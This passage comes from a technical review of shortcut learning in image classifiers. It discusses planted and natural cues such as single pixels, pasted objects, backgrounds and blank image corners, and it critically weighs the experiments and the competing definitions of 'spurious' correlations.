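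A two-layer ReLU network provably learns the cue first, and the cue's weights grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR signal can also grow exponentially early on, but their initial push is only about 1/√d as large. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples confidently, their error nearly vanishes and the XOR signal almost stops growing. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions.

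The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the share of exceptions has to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. It doesn't cover a bias that holds in a fixed share of examples, such as 95 percent. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of that case, the network eventually learned XOR when exceptions were common enough. Some of its units then specialised in the signal and others in the cue, and the network never fully lost the cue.

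They also analyse a simplified single unit, and derive how long the signal takes to overtake the cue:

time = log(√g / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), with g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

If the signal's initial strength s is 0.01, the time is about 13 units when 10 percent of the examples are exceptions, 59 when 1 percent are, and 404 when 0.1 percent are. Whether a network has "learned the bias" can therefore depend on when the experimenter stops training.

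Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found results that agree with the simulations in earlier experiments, reported in *Complexity Matters*. They used parity features, which multiply several inputs of +1 or −1. A parity with more inputs is harder to learn, so they could set the difficulty of the cue and of the genuine feature separately. Simpler cues delayed the genuine feature more, but even a cue almost as complex as the genuine feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, but above it the delay rose suddenly.

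When Qiu and colleagues gave their networks an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the genuine feature perfectly, even when the cue was right 99 percent of the time. On datasets of limited size, networks that learned the genuine feature more slowly also had worse final performance. The number of training pictures can therefore determine whether a network stops relying on the cue. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' coloured-bar result, where the network ignored a 90 percent correlation when it had enough training pictures.

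### Weight decay

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* proposes that weight decay determines when a network abandons a shortcut. The theory assumes that two solutions fit the training data, that the shortcut needs larger weights than the genuine features, and that training reaches the shortcut first. Weight decay then gradually shrinks the weights until the shortcut no longer works. The predicted delay is proportional to

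(1 / ηλ) × log(V_shortcut / V_genuine)

where η is the learning rate, λ is now the strength of the weight decay, and each V is the sum of squared weights for that solution. Halving the weight decay should double the delay.

The paper proves how long the weights take to shrink from the larger size to the smaller one. It assumes without proof that shortcuts need larger weights, and it contradicts this assumption at one point by arguing that training reaches the shortcut first because the shortcut has smaller weights. Smaller weights also don't guarantee that the network has moved to the genuine features. In the border experiment, the sum of squared weights fell by about two thirds late in training for both the best and the worst of the three ResNet18 networks, yet their accuracies on border-free pictures differed by almost 28 points.

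The experiments support the theory only in part. With coloured borders that matched the class 95 percent of the time, the small network's accuracy on border-free pictures was 58 to 69 percent with weak weight decay, 55 to 58 percent with moderate decay and 26 to 44 percent with strong decay. Under the theory, moderate decay should have worked best. The predicted relation between decay and delay didn't hold either. Moderate decay worked best for a ResNet18 without rescaling, which scored 60.0 percent with weak decay, 69.8 percent with moderate decay and 49.5 percent with strong decay.

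On Waterbirds, the small network's very low worst-group accuracy hardly changed when the weight decay varied by a factor of 10,000. According to the paper, this is because the theory applies only when the size of the weights clearly distinguishes the shortcut from the genuine solution, and on Waterbirds it doesn't. If so, an experimenter can't assume that the theory applies to a new dataset. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the strong weight penalty even lowered worst-group accuracy.

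### One pixel in fifty thousand

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) planted about the smallest cue possible, a single changed pixel in each CIFAR10 photograph, after enlarging the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly around typical values for each class. They then trained two large convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pretrained to classify ImageNet.

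Both networks were almost perfect on test pictures with the usual pixel. When the pixel came from another class, accuracy fell to chance or below. Without any planted pixel, accuracy was close to chance, though ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16. Availability therefore depends on more than size. A single pixel covers far less of the picture than Hermann and colleagues' circle, but it predicted the class perfectly and a network could detect it without recognising any shape.

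Neither pretraining on ImageNet nor earlier training on the same task stopped networks from relying on the planted pixels. Malhotra and colleagues first trained VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR10 pictures until it was right almost 90 percent of the time, then continued training with the pixels added. Its accuracy fell to zero when the pixel indicated another class and to near chance when there was no pixel, so it could no longer classify the ordinary pictures it had first learned.

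In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had a planted pixel. The network classified the other seven with almost 90 percent accuracy, so it had learned to recognise objects in general. On the three classes, its accuracy was almost 100 percent when the pixel was present and below chance when it was absent.

When the pixel appeared in only 90 percent of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without it rose to about 70 percent, compared with about 90 percent for a network trained without planted pixels. The 10 percent of training pictures that lacked the pixel were enough for the network to learn much of the real task. Weight decay lowered accuracy on pictures without the pixel.

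Malhotra and colleagues also changed what the network could easily extract by replacing the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars and smooth out fine detail. The network then classified pictures about equally well with the right pixel, the wrong one or none. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 pictures was about 70 percent instead of 95. The pixel was as predictive as before, so the network must have relied on it less because it was harder to extract.

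### Stronger inside the network but used no more

An easy feature can also take up more of a network's internal representations than its role in the outputs would suggest. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several unrelated features of each input through separate outputs. Each feature determined exactly one output, so all the features had the same role.

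In the simplest case, the input was 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one of them, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs. Yet the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the network's last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

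In networks trained on pictures of coloured, textured shapes, the most strongly represented feature depended on the network's design. It was colour in plain convolutional networks and shape in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. Both kinds learned colour fastest, so an experimenter can't infer how strongly a network represents a feature from how early the network learned it.

These experiments show that how strongly a network represents a cue is a poor measure of how much it relies on that cue. A scene classifier might represent a pasted dog much more strongly than bamboo and still give both the same weight in its answer. Because the features in the experiments were independent and none was a planted bias, the results don't show which one a network would use as a shortcut.

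### Pretraining, network size and the difficulty of the task

Pretraining can change which features are available, even though it didn't stop Malhotra and colleagues' networks from relying on the planted cue. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds. The background still affected its predictions, especially when it was clear and detailed, but they conclude that pretraining was beneficial. The two results are compatible because pretraining can make birds easier to recognise, while further training can still make the network depend on a perfect cue that is easy to detect.

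Networks rely more on a cue when the task is harder. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the complexity of the boundary between two classes in artificial data that also contained a simpler cue. As the boundary became more complex, a network of fixed size relied more on the cue. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that networks ignored a pasted object when the two scenes were easy to tell apart.

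In the same experiments, larger networks relied less on the cue. Hermann and colleagues found the opposite for deeper networks, and Sagawa and colleagues' widest networks did worst on exceptions. The results probably differ because extra capacity helps when a small network can't represent the genuine rule, but can do harm when the network uses it to memorise the exceptions. A result from one size of network is therefore weak evidence about a larger or smaller one, even with the same pictures.

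### When to measure, and how often

The two-weight model shows that a single measurement can be misleading. Trained on the same data from the same starting weights, it gets every exception wrong after 10 steps and every exception right after 200, so whether someone concludes that it learned the bias depends on when they test it.

An experimenter can save copies of the network throughout training and measure how much each one's accuracy drops when the cue is removed. If the drop is still shrinking at the end, longer training might eliminate it. If it has levelled off while the network still gets exceptions wrong, more of the same training probably won't help. An early copy doesn't reliably show the effect of the cue alone, however, because in some of Qiu and colleagues' experiments the networks learned the cue and the genuine feature at the same time.

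To learn about a kind of bias, the experimenter has to vary the cue's strength and size, the number of training pictures, the similarity of the classes and the random start. This is especially important because Qiu and colleagues found thresholds. Two strengths on the same side of a threshold can give nearly identical results, so an experimenter who tests only those two could wrongly conclude that strength doesn't matter.

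A claim such as "ResNets ignore pasted objects" requires results from all these settings. If one network ignores an umbrella pasted into 60 percent of kitchen images and 40 percent of office images, the result supports a much narrower claim about that umbrella, those rooms and that length of training.

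## Biases that nobody planted

Most datasets contain correlations that nobody added. People photograph fish in water and insects on leaves, and a hospital may scan every patient with a particular disease on the same machine. A planted cue is easy to study because the experimenter can remove, weaken or swap it. Researchers have to find an accidental cue before they can test whether networks rely on it.

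The best-known example of a network learning an accidental bias probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It did well on held-out photographs but failed on new ones. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen tried to trace the story and found versions that differ in the decade, the army, the number of photographs, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. None of them leads back to a report of the experiment.

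Branwen traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank detector might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen found no evidence that anyone confirmed this. In a similar story, a network recognised wolves by the snow around them. That network was real, but its makers had planted the bias to test whether people would notice, and the story presents it as an accident.

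The tank story is also told about two different faults. In some versions the network fails on held-out photographs from the original set, which suggests memorisation. In others it passes that test but fails on photographs taken elsewhere, which suggests a shortcut. Without test scores, nobody can tell which fault a version is about.

Branwen doubts that a modern network would learn brightness alone, partly because pretraining favours edges and shapes. Kim and colleagues' brightness experiment partly supports this doubt, because their biased networks had still mostly learned to recognise the animals.

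### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured a natural bias in *Noise or Signal*. They used nine broad ImageNet classes, including dog, insect and fish, with 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. They made background-only pictures by covering the box around each object with black or with strips copied from the rest of the picture. They avoided software that invents the missing part because it might fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

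They also cut out the objects along their outlines and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, of a random class, or always of the next class on the list. The last kind makes a mismatched test set.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified around 40 to 50 percent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks trained on different pictures.

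| Test pictures (accuracy in percent) | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on objects with random backgrounds | Trained on backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 73.2 | 49.1 |
| Object, background of its own class | 73.8 | 71.3 | 45.8 |
| Object, background of a random class | 53.6 | 71.5 | 17.1 |
| Object, background of the next class | 48.8 | 71.1 | 11.5 |
| Background only | 40.5 | 14.6 | 50.3 |

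The network trained on ordinary pictures lost 20 points of accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Rough edges from pasting can't explain this drop, because both sets consist of pasted objects. A comparison with ordinary pictures would have shown a drop of 32 points, 12 of them due to cutting and pasting alone.

The network trained with random backgrounds serves as an unbiased control. It scored about 71 percent regardless of the background, which is strong evidence that the correlation in the training pictures made the other network depend on backgrounds. The control did worse on ordinary pictures, partly because it did not use the background and partly, perhaps, because it had trained only on cutouts.

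Two of the paper's more striking figures need careful interpretation. Xiao and colleagues write that the ordinary network requires the background for about 35 percent of the pictures, meaning those it classified correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one. Some of those errors must come from the cutting and pasting, and others from a misleading background, so the network might have recognised some of these objects against a neutral background. Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5 percent of objects had at least one background that made a network choose the background's class. That figure describes the worst choice from a large collection, and a random background misleads the network much less often.

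The background-only scores may also reflect some information about the object. A network trained only on objects against plain black still scored about 23 percent on background-only pictures. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the size of the box covering the object reveals the object's size.

### Do more accurate networks depend less on backgrounds?

Xiao and colleagues also tested networks trained on all of ImageNet. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate when shown only backgrounds, but random backgrounds behind an object tended to mislead them less. The gap in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds was 13.6 points for the least accurate of the five networks they list, which was right on 67.9 percent of ImageNet pictures, and 7.8 points for the most accurate, which was right on 80.0 percent.

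The networks differ in design as well as accuracy, so the trend doesn't establish that raising a network's accuracy makes it depend less on backgrounds. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy, 77.2 and 77.6 percent, had gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points.

The team also could not explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps than networks trained on the nine classes. Splitting the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Changing the number of training pictures sixteenfold made no noticeable difference, although the gap for their standard ResNet-50 fell from 20.2 to 14.3 points when they trained it on a set about four times as large.

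More recent networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each pairing by how similar the object was to the background's original object. To measure similarity, they compared the weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class. Accuracy fell for every network, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar.

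With 1,000 possible classes, six representative networks correctly identified the missing object from the background alone in 13.3 percent of cases on average. However, Bersch and colleagues filled the gaps using the kind of software that Xiao and colleagues avoided. People supervised the filling, but the software may still have left or added clues about the object.

The decline also depends on how similarity is measured. Distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave a different curve. Accuracy rose on some backgrounds, more often scenes connected with people, as the pairing became less similar. So a claim that networks fail more on "stranger" backgrounds needs a definition of "strange."

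### Choosing backgrounds for a test

Several teams now build sets of backgrounds for this purpose. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025), for example, puts ImageNet objects on real scenes, textures, and plain or noisy backgrounds. A drawback of choosing backgrounds at random is that two sets can give different impressions of the same network.

In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (2025), Liao and Chen proposed a more systematic way to choose backgrounds. Their software labels a picture with keywords such as "sky" and "tree", then finds other keywords that often occur with them in the same pictures. It uses the keywords to pick 32 backgrounds, some closely related to the original and some less so. None contains an object from the classes under test.

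The researchers trained 250 networks on Xiao and colleagues' nine classes and plotted how much each network's output varied between backgrounds. Three people then judged from the plots whether backgrounds affected each network. Four networks had the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy, but the judges failed two, passed one and called the other borderline. One of the failed networks assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, and its object-sensitive units responded inconsistently when the background changed.

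The judges agreed more when the backgrounds came from the keyword method (0.649, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they were chosen at random (0.384). They agreed most (0.906) when all the backgrounds closely resembled the original, but those pictures activated only 13 percent of the network's units, compared with 65 percent for the keyword method.

The judges could agree and still be wrong, because nobody had established separately which of the 250 networks relied on backgrounds. Liao and Chen could check the judges' accuracy by adding networks with a planted background bias, along with their unbiased twins.

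### Signals in blank corners

Lior Shamir's group at Kansas State University has looked for biases that people can't see. The group cuts a small, seemingly blank square from the same corner of every picture, then trains and tests a network on the squares alone. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reviews earlier results of this kind. In Yale Faces B, a set of portraits, a network identified the person from a 20-by-20-pixel corner 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.57 percent for guessing. In Kvasir, a set of pictures from inside the digestive tract, accuracy from the corner was 30.75 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

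In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) ran the test on six more datasets with the VGG16 network. The last two columns below come from the altered-picture tests, which the group uses when no part of a picture is blank.

| Dataset (accuracy in percent) | Guessing | Corner only | Whole picture | After wavelet transform | After median filter |
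|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 10 | 17 | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Natural Images | 14.3 | 27.6 | 85 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| Lung CT scans | 25 | 44 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 5 | 27.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yale Faces | 6.7 | 17.7 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Caltech 20 | 5 | 12.7 | 36.6 | 35 | 39 |

On COIL-20, the network got 39 of the 140 test pictures (27.8 percent) right from the corner. Guessing would get about 7, so luck can't account for the result. The corners must contain something that differs between the objects, perhaps because the lighting or the camera changed slightly from one session to the next.

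The test can't show that the network with 100 percent accuracy on whole pictures also used the background. The network trained on the corners is a different network, with different weights, and it had nothing else to learn from. COIL-20 shows each object from 72 angles, five degrees apart, and most of these views are in the training set, so a network could easily score 100 percent on whole pictures by matching each object to a neighbouring view.

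To find out whether the original network relies on the background, an experimenter would have to keep its weights fixed, swap the blank areas between pictures of different objects, and count how many answers change. In Xiao and colleagues' table, the score of 50.3 percent after training on backgrounds shows that the signal exists, and the 20-point loss in a network trained on ordinary pictures shows that the network relies on it.

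A corner can also contain ordinary context. Natural Images includes a class of airplanes, and a blank blue corner may be sky. Erukude acknowledges that the test can confuse a blank background with context. The problem is smaller for COIL-20, where every object sat on the same turntable.

### When no part of the picture is blank

A lung scan may have no area that is clearly irrelevant, so Erukude and colleagues altered the whole picture instead. They did this in three ways and trained a new network on each kind of altered picture. A Fourier transform rewrites the picture as a sum of waves, and each pixel of the result gives the strength of one wave. A wavelet transform separates coarse structure from fine detail but preserves the location of each detail. A median filter replaces every pixel with the median of its 5-by-5-pixel neighbourhood, which removes specks and keeps edges.

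The Fourier transform lowered accuracy on every dataset, from 59 to 38 percent on Imagenette and from 100 to 80 percent on COIL-20, so it didn't help distinguish biased datasets from others. The wavelet transform clearly lowered accuracy on the two collections of varied photographs, but lowered it little or not at all on the other four datasets. Erukude and colleagues propose treating steady or rising accuracy after the wavelet transform as a warning sign of a possible hidden bias.

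The evidence for the rule is thin. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already at its maximum, and the increase on Yale Faces, from 70 to 80 percent, amounts to 9 pictures out of 90. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that portraits and turntable pictures vary little, so they may stay easy to classify after a transform that makes varied photographs harder, whether or not the background helps. Testing datasets made under controlled conditions but with the background signal removed would distinguish the two explanations. Erukude and colleagues caution that a negative result doesn't rule out bias.

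### Many kinds of information at once

Shamir's tests show that a signal exists but don't identify it. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to identify the signals that separate YFCC, CC and DataComp, the three collections that Liu and He's networks told apart. They reduced the pictures to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version. Guessing among the three collections would be correct 33.3 percent of the time.

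| What the pictures retain | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2 |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Distance of each point from the camera | 73.1 |
| Type of object or surface at each point | 69.8 |
| A one-sentence description, with no picture | 63.8 |
| All pixels, in random order | 52.2 |
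| One average colour | 48.5 |

Networks could tell the collections apart well above chance from every reduced version of the images. Some differences are easy to identify, such as YFCC's darker images and more frequent outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp's many digital graphics. Compression and image size seem to matter less. When Zeng and colleagues passed the images through a network that compresses and rebuilds them, which should remove many traces of the original compression and size, accuracy fell only to 77.4 percent.

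The scores can't be added up into shares of the bias. Accuracy is 40 points above chance with outlines alone, 46 with fine detail alone, and only 49 with full pictures, so outlines and fine detail must largely carry the same information. As with the blank corners, each score comes from a newly trained network, so the network trained on full pictures may have used outlines, colours, or a mixture that changes from picture to picture.

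### How natural biases differ from planted ones

Planted biases are usually stronger. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, note that test datasets usually pair the cue with its class more than 95 percent of the time. They describe a bias by two quantities. Its magnitude is how far the class frequencies among pictures with a feature a differ from those in the whole dataset:

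magnitude = KL( P(class), P(class | a) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The prevalence is the share of examples with any feature whose magnitude is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 1 in the usual test datasets, but 0.08 for sex and skateboards in the COCO photographs and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a table of criminal risk scores.

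The umbrella example shows why prevalence matters. With umbrellas in 95 percent of the kitchens and 5 percent of the offices, an umbrella has a magnitude of 0.83, and so does its absence, so every picture has a biased feature. If only 57 of 1,000 kitchens and 3 of 1,000 offices have umbrellas, a picture with an umbrella still shows a kitchen 95 percent of the time and the umbrella's magnitude is still 0.83, but its absence gives almost no information about the room. The prevalence is then 3 percent, and the umbrella rule from earlier is right only 52.7 percent of the time.

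Even if a network relied completely on those umbrellas, removing them would lower its average accuracy by less than 3 points. An experimenter who suspects that a network uses a rare natural cue should therefore measure the drop only on pictures that contain it.

Natural biases aren't always weak, however, as the low worst-group accuracy on CelebA's blond hair task showed.

Natural biases also involve more cues. A planted bias normally has one, and removing it leaves the network with only the class itself to use. Zeng and colleagues' collections differ in colour, shape, layout and content. If two cues always occur together and the network can use either one alone, removing one doesn't change its performance, even though it depends on the pair. So a small drop after removing one natural cue is weaker evidence that the network doesn't depend on that cue than the same drop would be for a planted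 one.

Most planted cues are easy for the experimenter to see, with exceptions such as Malhotra and colleagues' single pixel. But people can't see the signals in the blank image corners Shamir used, and Liu and He's volunteers were far worse than the networks at telling datasets apart. Inspecting the training images therefore can't rule out a natural bias, and a heat map that highlights a blank corner doesn't show a person what the signal is.

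The hardest difference to deal with is that natural cues are often difficult to separate from the class. An experimenter can paste a dog into any scene at random, but a fish's surroundings affect its lighting, its pose and how much of it is visible. Xiao and colleagues could separate object from background only by cutting up the images, which lowered accuracy by 12 points before they had changed the background's class. In a scene dataset, there may be no distinct object to cut out. Whether such context is legitimate evidence is a separate question.

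### Which results carry over

As with planted cues, networks come to depend on natural backgrounds that merely accompany the class, and this dependence largely disappears when the training data break the correlation. Xiao and colleagues' network trained with random backgrounds is direct evidence for both findings. The main controls also apply to natural backgrounds. Swapping in a background from another picture of the same class serves the same purpose as an irrelevant dummy, because the image still has the damage from editing but the correlation stays in place.

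The size of an injected bias's effect can't be used to estimate the effect of a natural one. A pasted dog caused a drop of 19 points, but a natural cue may be weaker, rarer or one of many.

A method's success at removing a planted bias is also a poor guide to how it will perform on other data. Nam and colleagues' method trains one network to pick up the bias, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first gets wrong. Kuang and colleagues tested it on coloured digits. With a strong bias in every picture, the method raised accuracy on pictures that went against the bias from 48.5 to 65.6 percent. With a weak and rare bias, it lowered that accuracy from 91.1 to 68.4 percent, and with no bias at all, it lowered overall accuracy from 94.1 to 70.2 percent.

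Kuang and colleagues explain that when most pictures have no biased feature, the first network learns the digits themselves from those pictures. The second network then gives little weight to the pictures it could learn most from. These weaker biases were still planted, so the experiment isolates the effect of the strength and prevalence of the bias. On CelebA, where the natural bias is strong, a related method raised the worst group's accuracy from 45.6 to 73.1 percent, but average accuracy fell from 95.8 to 80.5 percent.

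A method's failures on planted cues are probably a better guide to how it will handle natural biases than its successes are. If a heat map can't distinguish a network that relies on a visible hospital tag from one that ignores it, there is little reason to trust it to reveal reliance on a faint trace of the camera. Success with the tag is weaker evidence, because most natural biases would be harder to detect.

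## Shortcuts and genuine features in scene recognition

Suppose one network relies on beds to recognise bedrooms and another relies on pasted dogs to recognise bamboo forests. The tests described so far would give the same result for both, because removing the object changes the output in each case. Most people would still call the bed a genuine feature and the dog a shortcut, but it is hard to find a rule that separates the two and also works for other cues.

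The grass behind a sheep and a date stamp in the corner of a photograph are two more useful cues for trying out such rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label a green hillside with no animals "herd of grazing sheep". Balayn and colleagues printed date stamps on photographs of men and women. A similar cue appeared by accident in chest X-rays. A network learned to recognise individual hospitals, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia.

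### Several meanings of "spurious"

Researchers usually call a correlation "spurious" when they think a network shouldn't use it. In statistics, the word has the narrower meaning that two things go together by coincidence or because something else affects both. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from this definition. But Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80), and that a person wouldn't use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

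Harm is a reason to worry about the features a network relies on, but it doesn't reliably identify shortcuts, because relying on a real and stable correlation can also do harm. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, which often mentions minority groups. A filter that learns this correlation will penalise innocent mentions of those groups.

That leaves four tests for a genuine feature: whether it still predicts the class when conditions change, whether the designer intended the network to use it, whether it is tied to the class by cause or definition, and whether people would use it. The table applies these tests to the four cues, with separate rows for cause and definition.

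| Test | Bed, for "bedroom" | Pasted dog, for "bamboo forest" | Grass, for "sheep" | Date stamp, for "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps predicting | In homes, not in furniture shops | Only while someone keeps pasting | On farms, not on beaches | Only under the same stamping rule |
| Intended | Nobody specified | Depends on what "intended" means | No | Depends on what "intended" means |
| Tied by cause | Only through a common cause | Yes, through the pasting software | Yes | Yes, through the stamping |
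| Part of the definition | Largely | No | No | No |
| People would use it | Yes | Perhaps, once they noticed it | Partly | Perhaps, once they noticed it |

### Prediction under changed conditions

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from the intended rule by testing networks on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, where only the intended rule still works.

In one example, a small network without convolutional layers had to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once the positions no longer matched the shapes. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Finding out which rule the network learned requires pictures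 for which the rules give different answers.

Whether a feature is judged a shortcut therefore depends on which pattern the experimenter breaks. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of bedroom pictures and other pictures, and beds appear in 95 percent of the bedrooms and 5 percent of the rest. A rule that looks only for a bed is right 95 percent of the time. In a harder test set with the same split, half of the bedroom pictures are taken facing away from the bed, and 80 percent of the other pictures show beds in hospital wards and furniture shops. The rule is then right on half of the bedrooms and a fifth of the other pictures, or 35 percent overall.

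By this test the rule is a shortcut, even though a bed is clearly a genuine feature of a bedroom. The problem is that the rule relies on the bed alone. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about networks that recognise animals by the texture of their skin or fur. Texture is an important attribute of a cat, but the networks tend to classify by texture alone.

The dog and the stamp can also pass this test. A rule based on the dog would work indefinitely on pictures from Yang and Kim's pasting software, and the X-ray network did well at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify which new conditions they have in mind. Any correlation would break under some conceivable change, so if a feature had to survive every change to count as genuine, all correlations would be spurious.

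### The designer's intention

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that for complex problems people mostly can't write the solution down. For Places, Zhou and colleagues had workers judge whether each picture showed a bedroom, but never specified how a network should recognise one. The resulting labels therefore don't determine whether a network may use the wallpaper or the size of the window.

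With planted biases, "intended" can also mean two opposite things. Biswas and Balayn and colleagues wanted their networks to learn the planted cues, so the date stamp was literally an intended feature. It is a shortcut only relative to the task the labels describe, which is telling women from men.

The same part of a picture can be relevant to one task and background to another. In Yang and Kim's first experiment, one network had to identify the dog in a picture and another the bedroom around it. Grass is background if the label is "sheep" but part of the subject if the label is "pasture". Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of someone holding up a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for an angler, so only the fish counts as relevant, although the person holding it might describe the photograph as showing a proud moment.

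### Causes and definitions

A causal test, which checks whether changing one thing changes the other, does not reliably separate shortcuts from genuine features. Sheep go where there is grass to eat, so the grass is part of the reason they are in the picture, yet most researchers would call it a shortcut. The test does worse with the bed. Somebody's decision to sleep in a room explains both the bed and the name "bedroom", so the correlation has a common cause and is spurious in the statistical sense. The pasted dog, however, has a direct causal link to the label, because the software added it to every picture labelled "bamboo forest".

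Two variables with a common cause can also have a perfectly reliable correlation. Bell and Wang point out that the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Making the night brighter would not change the tides, but a model could still predict them fairly well from the brightness.

A better test is whether the cue is part of the thing the class names. One paper that Bell and Wang discuss calls flowers spurious for insects because a flower is not part of an insect. By the same reasoning, the bed is genuine and the dog, the grass and the stamp are spurious, which matches most people's judgement in all four cases.

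However, this test needs a definition of the class, and scenes don't have precise ones. Bookcases help to make a room a bookshop, but libraries have them too. A dog is irrelevant to a bamboo forest, but in the Places category for veterinarians' offices, it is a fairly good clue, though not strictly necessary.

### What people would use

People would certainly use the bed. They would also use the grass to some extent, because surroundings help people recognize objects. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people reacted faster to objects in expected places, although missing context affected people much less than it affects networks.

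Whether people would rely on the dog or the stamp depends on what they already know. Someone who knows bamboo would look for bamboo, but someone who had to learn ten unfamiliar categories from Yang and Kim's pictures alone might well settle on the dogs. Animals use such shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, until researchers discovered they were smelling the paint.

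There is also no single human way of seeing to compare a network with. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research tested people from Western, educated and rich societies, and that some findings about visual perception differed substantially in other societies. In medicine, matching people may not be the aim, since a network that detects signs of disease that doctors miss would be more useful than one that copies doctors.

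### Object detectors in scene networks

In a picture labelled "sheep", an experimenter can draw an outline around the sheep and treat everything else as context, but a scene has no such outline. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) state in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that scene categories are defined by the objects they contain and, to some extent, by how those objects are arranged.

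"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" examines a convolutional network trained on 2.4 million pictures from an early version of Places, with 205 scene labels and no object labels. To find which objects the network relied on, the researchers took scene photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They removed one object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network gave a wrong answer. The last objects left were roughly the minimum for a correct answer. They included the bed in 87 percent of bedrooms but a wall in only 28 percent, a bookcase in 96 percent of bookstores, and paintings in 81 percent of art galleries.

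This is evidence of reliance, although pictures with most of their contents missing are unlike anything the network saw in training.

The team also looked at the 256 units in the network's last convolutional layer. For each unit, online workers saw the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly and named what the pictures had in common. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a particular type of lamp. The scene network had more object detectors than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's labels name objects. Another 115 units in the scene network didn't detect any object, so the network may also use textures or parts of objects.

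The number of units devoted to an object correlated at only 0.54 with how common the object was in scene photographs, but at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. Training therefore seems to favour detectors for objects that tell scenes apart. A dog planted in every bamboo forest and nowhere else does this perfectly, so training could easily produce a detector for it, just as it produces one for beds.

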